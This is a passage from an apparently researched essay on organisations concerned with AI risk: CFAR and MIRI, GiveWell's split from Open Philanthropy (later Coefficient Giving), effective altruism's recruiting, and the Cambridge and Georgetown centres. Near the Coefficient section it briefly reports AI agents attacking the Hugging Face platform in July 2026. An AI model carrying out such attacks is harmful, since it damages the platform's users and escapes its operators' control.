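CFAR and MIRI were legally separate and had different names, but they overlapped in most other respects. Salamon moved from one to the other at Yudkowsky's suggestion, and a workshop participant wrote in 2016 that the two shared staff and office space. In July 2015 CFAR ran a three-week summer programme for MIRI. When Open Philanthropy gave CFAR about $1 million in 2016, it expressed doubts about CFAR's management and said CFAR had made only limited improvements over two years. It named the summer programme as a possible exception, which it understood to have been fairly good at recruiting staff for MIRI.

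Salamon was franker about the money in a year-end fundraising post, *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025). She wrote that between 2012 and 2020, a large majority of donations came from people concerned about AI risk. They gave because CFAR found recruits for MIRI, or because they believed it would help in some other way. Effective altruists also paid a significant part of the workshop fees.

She also described how this had affected her teaching. She was frightened about AI all the time, and although she tried to set that aside at workshops and take an interest in the guests, she was also there to make progress on the problem. She thought the guests most worth inviting back were mainly those who might do good safety research, give money or spread the group's culture. She was too tired to notice much about people with other talents. Salamon gave this account nearly a decade after the events, while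 raising money for a new CFAR, so she had reasons to contrast it sharply with the old one. But her admissions were unflattering, and they are consistent with what Open Philanthropy had praised in 2016.

At CFAR, the pressure to show countable results favoured AI over the more respectable cause of teaching rationality. Donors could count the people MIRI hired after a workshop, but could not easily measure whether a nurse or a lawyer now reasoned better. Registering a second organisation did not change these incentives, because much the same donors funded both MIRI and CFAR.

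### The announcements of December 2016

Salamon announced the new focus on 3 December 2016. She wrote that CFAR cared a great deal about AI safety, and that poor collective thinking held the field back more than a shortage of people who said they supported it. CFAR would therefore try to improve how people thought, individually and collectively, within the fairly small groups working on existential risk. It would concentrate on AI researchers and students, effective altruists choosing careers, and enthusiasts who wanted to make reasoning techniques work on subjects as confusing as AI.

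She promised not to recruit people to CFAR's own opinions, because nobody yet had opinions about AI safety good enough to copy. She called the alternative "Brier boosting", after a measure of forecasting accuracy. The Brier score for a single forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 80% to something that then happened scores 0.04, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Readers pointed out that lower Brier scores are better, so boosting them would mean making people worse at forecasting.

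The announcement partly changed CFAR's direction and partly disclosed an existing aim. Salamon said that CFAR had been reasoning "partly" backwards from the problem of AI for years. She said general workshops would continue with about as much development time as before, both because an independent community of reasoners was valuable and because CFAR still needed the fees. When she wrote "we believe", she meant that CFAR would act as though a statement were true, and individual staff members remained free to disagree.

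A week later CFAR published a mission statement, which did little to clarify matters. In the replies to *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)*, one reader listed nine jargon phrases from the first few paragraphs. Another said it felt less like a mission statement than like "Anna's thoughts on CFAR's identity", and a third pointed out that "existential risk" and "AI safety" appeared without definition.

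Several people told Salamon in private that they thought AI safety incredibly important, and for that very reason wanted CFAR to stay cause-neutral, so that it could attract people whom an explicit focus on AI would make wary. She answered them on 12 December in *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*. CFAR would keep three things that people valued in cause neutrality:

- Staff would give participants all the information that the participants themselves would want, even if the staff thought some of it misleading or likely to lead to the "wrong" conclusion.
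- They would introduce participants to skilled thinkers of any viewpoint, and let them develop their own values and arguments.
- They would treat participants as those people would wish to be treated, and use no method that would work less well if the participants knew how it worked.

CFAR would not spread its attention evenly over all the uses of clear thinking or all kinds of people. Salamon wrote that it was too small for that and would suffer "horrible dilution" if it tried. Its staff also would not pretend to have no views of their own.

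The third promise is a good test for any organisation with a second aim. CFAR probably failed it with at least some participants before 2016.

Two of the founders had also misjudged what the organisation would be for. In a footnote, Salamon wrote that she had "goofed this up historically", most notably with Smith and Galef, who had joined in 2012 to create a cause-neutral organisation. She blamed poor planning, and compared her mistake to promising a friend a project by Tuesday and then not finishing it. Even if that explanation is right, the cause-neutral description had settled little about the organisation's purpose. If two of the four founders could misjudge that purpose, participants who knew the organisation from its website were unlikely to get it right.

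Galef stepped down as president at the end of the year, and Salamon took over. Galef then started a small project, first called Convergence and later the Update Project, to help people in technology and academia resolve disagreements. Salamon said the project would operate under CFAR for the time being but would take no position on AI. Within days of giving up cause neutrality, CFAR was thus preparing a cause-neutral spin-off.

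### What participants and donors objected to

A participant who had greatly enjoyed that year's May workshop wrote in a comment on *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that they had gone partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI. They fully supported teaching rationality, were very sceptical of much of MIRI's work but willing to be convinced, and worried about what friends would think. The reaction they most feared was "oh, the basilisk people?", a reference to a notorious LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who did not help create it.

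This person knew about the shared staff and offices, and wrote that CFAR "at least pretends to be separate", but the separate name had still been enough. People who attend a workshop may want to be able to tell their friends that it has nothing to do with AI, and a legal separation lets them do so even when they know how little it means in practice. This is only one case, though the participant doubted that it was the only one.

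Two donors said they would probably stop giving or had already stopped. One said that uncertainty about CFAR's neutrality had already limited their giving, and offered to give more to a truly neutral replacement. The other was a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the first camps in 2011. Both described their donations as modest, and a third reader promised to keep giving. CFAR's finances show no sign of a wider withdrawal. Its next fundraiser raised $759,829 against a target of $740,000, and in January 2018 Open Philanthropy granted it another $1 million for general support. The loss may have affected the makeup of CFAR's donors more than its income, since the people most likely to leave were those who funded the teaching for its own sake.

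The lawyer made the most serious argument in the dispute. If CFAR officially held that AI risk was the most important cause, and its staff worked and socialised almost entirely with people who agreed, they would be strongly tempted to find and teach only methods of reasoning that led to that conclusion. This could happen even if everyone was honest, because people who care intensely about AI may think alike in other ways, and a group of them would never learn what people who think differently could teach them.

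He added that AI risk was a bad subject for testing methods of thinking. A layman can check whether the climate is warming or how many nuclear warheads remain, but only experts could judge progress on AI, and CFAR was proposing to train those experts. He asked how many would be willing to tell their teachers that they had failed.

He still wanted CFAR to work on AI. He thought that two seminars each quarter for AI researchers and two for the public would be better than four for AI researchers, even for reducing AI risk, because the public seminars would bring in methods that the researchers lacked. He also suggested that leaders preoccupied with AI should recruit some other leaders who cared about different things, instead of changing the mission to match their preoccupation.

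Other readers wondered whether the people who could affect AI needed the training at all. One argued that anyone who had mastered AI must already think well, and that AI safety needed philosophers and engineers working together, much as medical ethics brings together philosophers and doctors. Another replied with an example of an expert failing to apply what he knew. Kahneman, who had studied people's habit of underestimating how long their projects will take, once led a team writing a textbook on judgement, whose members expected to finish in about two years. One of them then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and that none had finished in under seven years. A third reader concluded that if Kahneman could not escape an error he had helped to discover, a four-day workshop might not help anyone else to do so. Others thought this went too far, since knowing about an error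 might reduce it without removing it.

### The proposal for two organisations

One commenter proposed leaving CFAR as it was and creating a new organisation for AI. The commenter argued that the community was growing and could support both, as it had when Open Philanthropy split off from GiveWell. The new organisation could teach reasoning to people working on AI safety while CFAR pursued rationality for its own sake. Participants would then feel less pressure to accept the community's view of AI without thinking it through. The commenter considered the risk to CFAR's reputation only a mild drawback, because a close link with AI safety might help as well as hurt.

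The replies were about either honesty or coordination. Several readers were relieved that CFAR would be open about its goals. One reader who thought AI safety unimportant disliked the goals but welcomed the openness. After the second post, the commenter who had proposed two organisations agreed that an organisation should not hide its views. The commenter became more sympathetic to the change but was still unsure whether two organisations would be better, and advised CFAR to avoid taking unnecessary positions.

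A reader replying to the lawyer made the argument about coordination. If everyone in a group knows that the others are committed to AI safety, and knows that the others know it too, members can make plans that depend on one another. If CFAR kept presenting itself as roughly cause-neutral, nobody could safely assume that its staff, supporters or workshop participants shared that commitment. The reader added that a public change of mission might persuade others to take the cause more seriously.

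Neither reply fully answers the proposal. Honesty required only a plain notice on CFAR's website, and CFAR could have kept teaching everyone. Coordination is a good reason to have a group whose members all share the aim, but a new organisation could have been that group. The obstacles were practical. The leaders wanted to work on AI, most donors wanted them to, and CFAR thought it was too small to do everything. A cause-neutral organisation would have needed other leaders and other donors, and apart from Galef's project, nobody was offering to run one. A supporter of the change said that CFAR would probably help if anyone came forward.

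### CFAR's account of its own effects

In January 2017 CFAR published case studies of its effect on existential risk. Rice and Naik report that the studies covered MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Arbital, an online discussion platform. CFAR chose and judged the cases itself, so they show what it considered its best work and cannot serve as an independent evaluation.

Readers in the December debate had already described how such an effect might have come about. The leaders of the Future of Life Institute had attended CFAR workshops, which had also inspired many of its volunteers. The institute then held a conference that brought Elon Musk together with leading AI researchers, and Musk pledged $10 million to AI safety. Each step is plausible. But crediting CFAR with the result requires knowing what the same people would have done without the workshops, and people who give up four days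 to study their own reasoning may already be likely to start ambitious projects. Comparing attendees with similar people who applied but did not attend would have provided better evidence than counting successful alumni.

The dates matter more than the size of the claim, because all of this happened before December 2016, while CFAR still presented itself as cause-neutral. If its own account is right, CFAR made its largest contributions to AI safety when a sceptic could attend a workshop without feeling recruited. The people who had approached Salamon in private were afraid of losing that. However, CFAR was also younger then, its alumni were more enthusiastic, and far fewer groups were competing to introduce people to AI risk.

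### A hiring ground, a pause and a new start

CFAR worked more closely with MIRI after the change. In February 2018 the two ran their first joint workshop on AI risk for computer scientists, which combined CFAR's methods with forecasting and the technical problems of AI safety. They held seven more that year and many more in 2019. The fear that general teaching would vanish was wrong, or at least premature, because general workshops continued. In December 2019 CFAR reported two in Prague, with the highest ratings of any it had held in Europe. The title of its website from about that time, *Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity’s future*, included both aims.

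CFAR handed off some of its general programmes, including its European summer school, which went in 2019 to a separate organisation led by a CFAR associate, Jan Kulveit. Its funding also became less certain. After criticism of how a CFAR council had handled allegations against a member of the community, CFAR ran no fundraiser in 2018, and a grant from an effective altruist fund helped it avoid major cuts. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy gave it a $375,000 "exit grant", enough for about a year. By June 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it over $3.5 million in total, according to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $1.6 million.

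The pandemic stopped the workshops in 2020, and the staff took what they called a sabbatical. Salamon says she also changed her mind that year about which kinds of organisation could make anything better, in a way she finds hard to put into words. Apart from a short series in the Czech Republic in 2022, CFAR did little public teaching until she restarted it in 2025. She estimates that about 1,900 people had attended one of its longer programmes by then.

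The new CFAR has no full-time instructors. About eight part-time staff develop the courses, and Salamon thinks working part-time is healthier for them and makes it easier to ask whether the organisation should close. Two-thirds of a workshop is the old material, and the rest encourages people to respect their own motives instead of managing themselves by rules. CFAR's *Mission* names AI, engineered weapons and climate change as problems that human intelligence will cause, and describes the organisation as a place where enthusiasts can compare notes on how their minds work.

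The most important change is in how Salamon wants to treat participants. She writes in *What's going on at CFAR?* that staff often used to try to do something *to* people, and that many participants came wanting this. She now tries not to influence anyone unless she is equally willing to let that person change her. After the November 2025 workshop, she reported that the instructors had relaxed and enjoyed the participants' company, and that one instructor said he no longer felt "at war" with them. These are a founder's impressions in a fundraising appeal, but they suggest that the secondary aim had strained the instructors as well as raising a question of honesty towards participants.

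It is unclear whether a CFAR of this kind can support itself financially. Salamon says it has no proven plan for financial stability. In its appeal on the funding site Manifund, CFAR reported receiving $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor during 2025. The year-end fundraiser fell short of its goal but helped pay for a workshop in January 2026 and preparations for another in September. For most of its history CFAR depended on money from people who wanted recruits for AI safety, and it has not yet found enough people willing to pay for work on clear thinking alone.

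## GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and effective altruism

In the dispute over CFAR, the commenter who wanted two organisations cited as a precedent Open Philanthropy, a funder that was separating from its parent, the charity evaluator GiveWell. Both belong to effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good with limited resources. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the movement focuses both on proven remedies that bring results soon and on possible long-term catastrophes, including those that AI might cause.

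Effective altruism's funders eventually split carefully measured work on global poverty and more speculative giving into separate organisations. The movement's recruiters kept poverty and extinction risk together for longer, and critics accused them of using poverty to draw people towards work on extinction.

### Karnofsky's early doubts about AI charities

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to recommend charities with strong evidence behind them. By 2010 some of its followers were asking about the Singularity Institute. In *Singularity Summit*, Karnofsky (2010) replied that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

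He explained in the comments that he distrusted stories with huge stakes and no serious evidence, not low probabilities in themselves. He would pay to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, which comes to one death on average, if he trusted the figures. He compared the stories he distrusted to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising an absurdly large reward. He also thought that projects with tangible results in the short or medium term were more accountable, because events could prove them wrong.

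A reader, Nick Beckstead, answered that a person can be confident a probability exceeds some low threshold without knowing what it is. He believed that a lifetime of effective donations could lower the odds of an existential catastrophe by one in a billion. That would save seven lives on average, counting only the seven billion people then alive. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) estimates that $427 million of grants will save about 86,000 lives, or roughly $5,000 a life, so someone who gave $5,000 a year for forty years might save forty. Donations to reduce existential risk would therefore save more lives only if future generations count too, or if the donations lower the risk by much more than Beckstead claimed.

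Another reader pointed out that GiveWell's usual method could not handle the subject. Karnofsky agreed and said he hoped to broaden GiveWell's work. A third reader suggested that charities working on present suffering should also take on existential risk. For the next six years, GiveWell in effect worked on both.

### From a new brand to a new company

In 2011 GiveWell opened a division called GiveWell Labs, which could consider any cause and any type of grant. Its partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures paid most of the division's costs and funded most of the grants it found.

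The two programmes separated in stages. In 2014 the division became the Open Philanthropy Project. Open Philanthropy (2014) said that its work was becoming extremely different from GiveWell's, and that a separate brand was a step towards possible separate organisations. By 2016 most staff worked wholly or almost wholly on one programme. GiveWell had hoped to finish the legal split by the end of that year but did not, though GiveWell (2017) reported that the two teams already operated separately. The split took effect on 1 June 2017.

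In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) gave three main reasons for separating the two organisations. First, the two programmes used very different criteria, and he thought they would not have chosen to merge if they had first met in 2017. Second, they needed different reputations. GiveWell was known as thorough and fairly uncontroversial, and Open Philanthropy's "significantly more debatable work" might damage that reputation. Third, as a limited liability company, Open Philanthropy could legally recommend investments, gifts to lobbying bodies and perhaps even political donations, though it would lose the tax deduction on its own running costs.

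Part of the second reason is less common in the other cases. Karnofsky said that some people had misunderstood which grants Open Philanthropy wanted to make because they associated it with GiveWell's demand for evidence. GiveWell's reputation was getting in the way of Open Philanthropy's more speculative work. A researcher with an untested idea, for example, might not have applied for a grant.

GiveWell described the transaction in unusual detail. Board members Tuna, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld were to have roles in the new company, and four others formed a committee to negotiate without them. GiveWell hired outside lawyers and a valuation firm, and sold the programme's assets to the company for $2.65 million. Fifteen employees moved to the company, including Karnofsky, who gave up his post as GiveWell's co-executive director.

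Much stayed the same at first. The two organisations still shared an office, on a lease that ran to March 2019, and Open Philanthropy donated GiveWell's space. Hassenfeld, now GiveWell's sole executive director, still spent 10–20% of his time on Open Philanthropy's work, and about nine colleagues also provided services to it. They recorded their hours so that each organisation paid its share. Tuna and Karnofsky stayed on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld joined Open Philanthropy's.

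GiveWell and Open Philanthropy separated more fully than CFAR and MIRI did. A donor could support GiveWell without supporting Open Philanthropy, and GiveWell published the remaining connections. By December 2025, GiveWell (2017) reported, on a page it keeps up to date, that the two had separate staff and finances. Tuna still sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld sits on Open Philanthropy's. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024.

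### A funder that kept both aims

Karnofsky's announcement gave plant-based meat, housing and criminal justice as examples of unusual giving, and did not mention AI or extinction. The split therefore separated giving with measured results from giving whose value was open to debate. Afterwards GiveWell did one kind of work, while Open Philanthropy still worked on both mainstream issues and existential risk.

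Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that outsiders treated the old name as another word for Good Ventures, although the organisation now advised other donors too. They also confused it with better-known organisations. The word "open" had partly referred to publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, which the organisation had stopped doing as it grew.

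Along with the new name came a more substantial change. Each programme became a fund that outside donors can join, so a donor can now pay for work against lead poisoning without also funding work on AI. Karnofsky had wanted the 2017 split to give donors that kind of choice, and the funds offer it inside one organisation. Good Ventures can still move its own money to AI when someone else pays for the work on lead. The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free* reports that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health. The work on existential risk probably still depends heavily on Tuna and Moskovitz.

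Coefficient also judges different causes by different methods. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it can track lead in people's blood, or at least in spices and paint, but cannot measure a fall in the chance of a bioterrorist catastrophe. For causes like the latter, it relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. It divides its money among several "worldviews" so that one set of moral assumptions does not determine all its spending. This is close to fixing each team's share of the budget in advance.

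Coefficient's existential-risk work has remained active alongside its work on malaria and housing. Coefficient says it began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT's release. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which Coefficient helped to start and still funds, was among the groups OpenAI turned to after AI agents attacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

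### What the two organisations have moved

| | GiveWell | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| Total directed | More than $3.5 billion by September 2026 | More than $5 billion from 2014 to May 2026 |
| Latest full year | $427 million (February 2025 to January 2026) | More than $1 billion (2025) |

GiveWell's total comes from GiveWell (2019), a page it updated in October 2026. Coefficient's figures come from its press release *Coefficient Giving Launches $200 Million* and from *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). The totals overlap because Coefficient has long paid for grants that GiveWell recommends.

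GiveWell looked financially independent in its 2025 reporting year. It raised $616 million, 84% from individuals and family foundations and 16% from Coefficient. Coefficient paid about $40,000 of GiveWell's $23 million in running costs. GiveWell lets no single donor pay more than a fifth of those costs in any year.

GiveWell had not expected Coefficient's support to continue past 2025, but in July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment for that year to $1 billion. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced the next increase on 30 November. Over the three years, the commitments average $1.5 billion a year, more than twice what GiveWell raised from all donors in 2025. Coefficient used to pay the charities directly, but GiveWell will receive $2 billion of this money, for malaria, and make the grants itself. GiveWell's plans increasingly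 depend on one couple's fortune, even though the two organisations' staff are more separate than in 2017.

Some money from work on catastrophic risk may pay for mosquito nets. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (October 2026) announced that Coefficient had promised the foundation future shares from those investments.

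### The pledge that changed its wording

The groups that recruited members took a different approach. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009. Members promised to give at least a tenth of their income to the organisations that could do most for people in developing countries. Around the end of 2014 the group widened the promise to cover helping others in general, so people who gave to AI safety charities could honestly sign it. The current pledge refers only to "effective charities", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Its signatories include Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, two founders of the AI company Anthropic.

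The group described itself as cause-neutral, but its supporters meant different things by that. Some meant that it chose causes by impartially estimating the good they would do. Others meant that it supported several causes, or that it built up money and talent that could serve any cause. None of these meanings implies that the organisers are undecided. Someone can compare poverty and AI impartially, conclude firmly that AI matters more, and still call the process neutral. But a student who hears "cause-neutral" at a first meeting may reasonably think that nobody there has reached a conclusion.

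In 2011 the founders created the Centre for Effective Altruism as a single legal entity for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, a careers service. Other projects joined later. The arrangement saved on administration, and it meant that the same charity was responsible for a poverty pledge and for advice to work on preventing extinction. Its legal successor, Effective Ventures, began to make its projects independent after 2022, but by then the public had known them as one movement for a decade.

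### The bait-and-switch criticism

Critics say that effective altruism attracts newcomers with appeals to help the poor and then steers them towards AI. The usual introduction is Peter Singer's argument that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give money to save a distant one. This argument doesn't depend on any view about AI. Mollie Gleiberman gives the fullest version of the criticism in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023). She argues that the movement addressed the public in the language of charity and evidence, while its core members were mainly concerned with existential risk.

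The best evidence comes from the movement itself. When the Centre for Effective Altruism published a new introductory handbook in 2018, members complained that it gave far more space to AI and the long-term future than to poverty or animals. In an online discussion after MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* in 2022, one participant called the community a vital source of talent for work such as AI safety and expected it to shift further in that direction. Another replied that leaders' deliberate decisions had produced the shift. The first answered that people read the arguments and make up their own minds.

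The leaders' careers give that answer some support. Karnofsky published his doubts about the Singularity Institute in 2010 and still held them in January 2012. He later ran a funder that made AI safety one of its main causes, and he now works at Anthropic. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, joined to research global health and was at first a little sceptical of the focus on AI. Neither man seems to have been tricked, but both had unusual access to the evidence and years to consider it. A student whose new friends, first job and conference invitations all come from people worried about AI has social and professional reasons to agree with them, as well as the argument itself.

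The second reply is that the aims were always public. GiveWell's readers could see Karnofsky's view of AI on its blog in 2010, and 80,000 Hours ranked AI among the most pressing problems on its website for years. This refutes the claim that the movement kept AI secret, but newcomers may still not have known, since few people read an organisation's whole website before attending a talk about malaria. Salamon's test for CFAR also applies here: if fewer people would attend the talk after hearing that many of the organisers work on AI, the organisers gain something by not mentioning it.

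A third, strong reply is that the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving has gone to global health, and few people would spend billions of dollars just to attract recruits. The criticism therefore applies more to the movement's recruiting than to its grants, since a movement can sincerely fund mosquito nets and also use that work to find AI researchers.

### Surveys of members' priorities

Rethink Priorities, a research group within the movement, regularly surveys people who identify with effective altruism. In its 2019 survey, about 42% said they had changed their main cause since joining. Of these, 57% had previously prioritised global poverty, and 54% now prioritised the long-term future and existential risk. More engaged respondents also tended to favour long-term causes more.

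The figures fit the criticism, but the shift is smaller than the criticism suggests. Most respondents had not changed cause. Even if everyone who moved towards the long-term future had come from poverty, they would make up about 23% of the sample. Based on the two percentages alone, the share who moved from poverty to the long-term future could be as low as 5%, since many of those who left poverty could have gone to animal welfare or to building the movement.

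A survey of current members also misses those who left. Suppose 100 people join, 60 to work on poverty and 40 to work on AI, and half of the poverty group later leaves because the meetings are all about AI. A survey would then reach 30 people who favour work on poverty and 40 who favour work on AI. Support for poverty work would seem to have fallen from 60% to 43%, although nobody had changed their mind. More engaged members could also seem to have been converted to AI, when they had favoured it from the start and were more likely to stay.

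The answers also cannot show why someone moved, because good arguments, social pressure and progress in AI would all lead to the same response. A better study would ask newcomers at their first event what they thought the group was for, then follow all of them for several years, including those who stopped coming.

### 80,000 Hours puts AI first

80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. It thought such AI, which could do most intellectual work as well as people, might exist by 2030, leaving little time for anything else. It kept its older articles on other problems online but planned to put most of its new effort into AI.

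The change made the organisation easier to understand and made the bait-and-switch criticism less applicable to people who arrived afterwards. It also removed a well-known route into the movement for people who cared about other causes. In the 2022 discussion, one participant suggested telling machine-learning researchers directly that their systems were becoming dangerously powerful, instead of starting with poverty and the moral importance of the far future. Three years later, it was much easier to raise the subject directly because AI was constantly in the news.

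## University centres at Cambridge and Georgetown

People who worry about human extinction have also founded or funded research centres at universities, whose names officials already trust. At Cambridge, the founders of a centre on extinction helped open a second one that studies AI more broadly. At Georgetown University in Washington, Open Philanthropy funded a centre that advises the US government on AI and national security. One of that centre's early staff then started a fellowship programme, and critics accused Open Philanthropy of using the programme to spread a fear of extinction in Congress.

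### Two centres in one university

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*. They announced the centre, whose name makes its purpose clear, in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. Its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, and CSER says it then grew quickly to a full-time team of fourteen. The team studies biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI, and how to manage extreme technological risk in general.

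In December 2015 the university announced a second centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research in many subjects, gave it £10 million (University of Cambridge, 2015). Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, described a ten-year centre led by Price and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani. It had branches at Oxford under Nick Bostrom, Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan, and Berkeley under Stuart Russell.

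Descriptions of CFI's subject varied. Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures* mentioned only the "long-term impacts" of AI, while CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* said CFI would study AI's effects "both short and long term". Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* reported that CFI's projects ranged from value alignment to the regulation of autonomous weapons when it opened in 2016.

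CSER covers every technology that might end humanity, while CFI covers all the effects of AI, so both study AI's extreme risks. The centres also had some people in common, including Price, who co-founded CSER and led CFI. Stephen Cave of CFI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER wrote the 2019 paper on bridging near-term and long-term concerns.

Their publications don't divide neatly either. In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and his CFI colleague Kanta Dihal examined why films and stock images so often show intelligent machines as white, a mainstream concern about bias. CSER's Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that scientists had neglected the worst possible outcomes of climate change. But CSER also helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on crimes and attacks that were already possible or might be within about five years.

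The two centres had different funders at first. Business Insider's *Cambridge University is opening a £10 million centre to study the impact* described CSER as funded by Tallinn. A donor who cared only about extinction could support CSER without paying for research on stock images, and the Leverhulme Trust's funding did not depend on concern about extinction.

### One institute since 2023

In November 2023 Cambridge put CSER, CFI and a third centre, on human-inspired AI, under a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, with Cave as its director. The institute called itself a "useful umbrella structure" within which the centres would continue their own work. None of the three had been a separate legal body, because all belong to the university. The arrangement resembles the holistic institution that Bristow and colleagues recommend.

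Cambridge thus moved towards combination while several other organisations were separating, and CSER's message does not appear to have softened. In August 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity still described CSER as dedicated to risks that could cause "human extinction or civilisational collapse". Cave talks about disasters of different scales. In BBC News' *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology and Humanity*, he warned that technology could provoke the collapse of democracy and all-out war.

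A university can also close a centre. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, CFI's partner at Oxford, closed in April 2024 after its host, the Faculty of Philosophy, stopped it from raising money and hiring. CFI's problem is more ordinary: its ten-year grant was due to run out around the centre's tenth anniversary in 2026.

### A national security think tank at Georgetown

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy granted Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That was about $11 million a year, compared with about $1.5 million a year for CFI and its branches. Georgetown named the funder when it announced the centre. On the same day, Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, directed readers to a page giving the reasons for the grant.

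Open Philanthropy's page *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Open Philanthropy argued that national security officials were often too concerned with technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents or arms races. It feared that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make those dangers much worse, so it wanted officials to have good advice before they faced major decisions about AI.

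CSET's funder also published its concerns that useful advice might not yet be possible and that the centre might bring on regulation too early by drawing attention to AI. CSET's staff reviewed the page before it appeared, so they knew how the funder had explained the gift.

CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence community. Most of his senior colleagues also came from government or universities, including William Hannas, who had been the Central Intelligence Agency's main open-source analyst of Chinese science. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy itself. By 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports.

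### Chips, talent and China

CSET worked on problems that defence officials already had. In *AI Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained why advanced AI depends on specialised chips, and noted that the United States and its allies dominated the means of making them. That dominance gave their governments a way to limit China's supply. Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues found in *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019) that most foreign students who earned AI doctorates in America stayed to work there, and warned that immigration rules might drive them away. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), CSET researchers read hundreds of Chinese military purchase records to find out what the army was buying AI for.

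Some of this work openly addressed Open Philanthropy's concern. In *AI Accidents* (2021), Toner and Zachary Arnold warned of failures in systems that people had come to rely on. But much of the research served the aim of U.S. leadership in AI, which Open Philanthropy had called dangerous when pursued alone. Zwetsloot later said that his team had asked how to find the scientists and engineers "necessary for the U.S. to lead in A.I."

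This would have been a strange use of $55 million if the centre had existed only to spread a fear of extinction. CSET's publications fit the argument that a secure American lead would give the country time to be careful, but they also fit the view that CSET had adopted its audience's priorities, which would be a form of drift.

The clearest evidence of CSET's influence is where its people went. Matheny moved to the White House in 2021, where he oversaw policy on technology and national security. Ben Buchanan, another founding member, later became the White House special adviser on AI. CSET's next director, Dewey Murdick, testified to a Senate panel in September 2023.

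Particular decisions are harder to trace to the centre. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. CSET had published arguments for such limits well before then, but the department had its own experts and many other advisers.

Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left, but he did leave and it increased its funding. Its database records grants of $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August. CSET announced the increase as $42 million, which differs slightly, but the total for 2019 to 2025 is a little over $100 million by either set of figures. The centre also received money from the Hewlett Foundation and others, but never enough to replace its main donor.

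### The Horizon fellowships

While hiring for CSET in 2019, Zwetsloot met people who understood AI well but had never worked in policy. They were risky to employ, and he knew of few programmes that would train them. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this gave him the idea for the Horizon Institute for Public Service (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). Horizon gives its fellows about ten weeks of part-time training and helps them find a host, which can be a congressional office, federal department or think tank. Horizon pays the fellows for a year or two, so the host gets a technical expert without paying for one. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023.

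Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022. Zwetsloot did not yet have his own charity, so he ran the programme as a consultant to Open Philanthropy until Horizon became a separate nonprofit. He describes the relationship as "really hands-off" from the beginning.

In October 2023 the news organisation Politico published Brendan Bordelon's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon (2023) reported that Horizon had fellows with all three senators who were leading AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Loi and colleagues also criticised the fellow who worked for one of these senators, Martin Heinrich. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at RAND, a large policy research organisation that Matheny now led. The critics in the article made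 three charges, and the evidence for each is different.

### Distraction, profit and concealment

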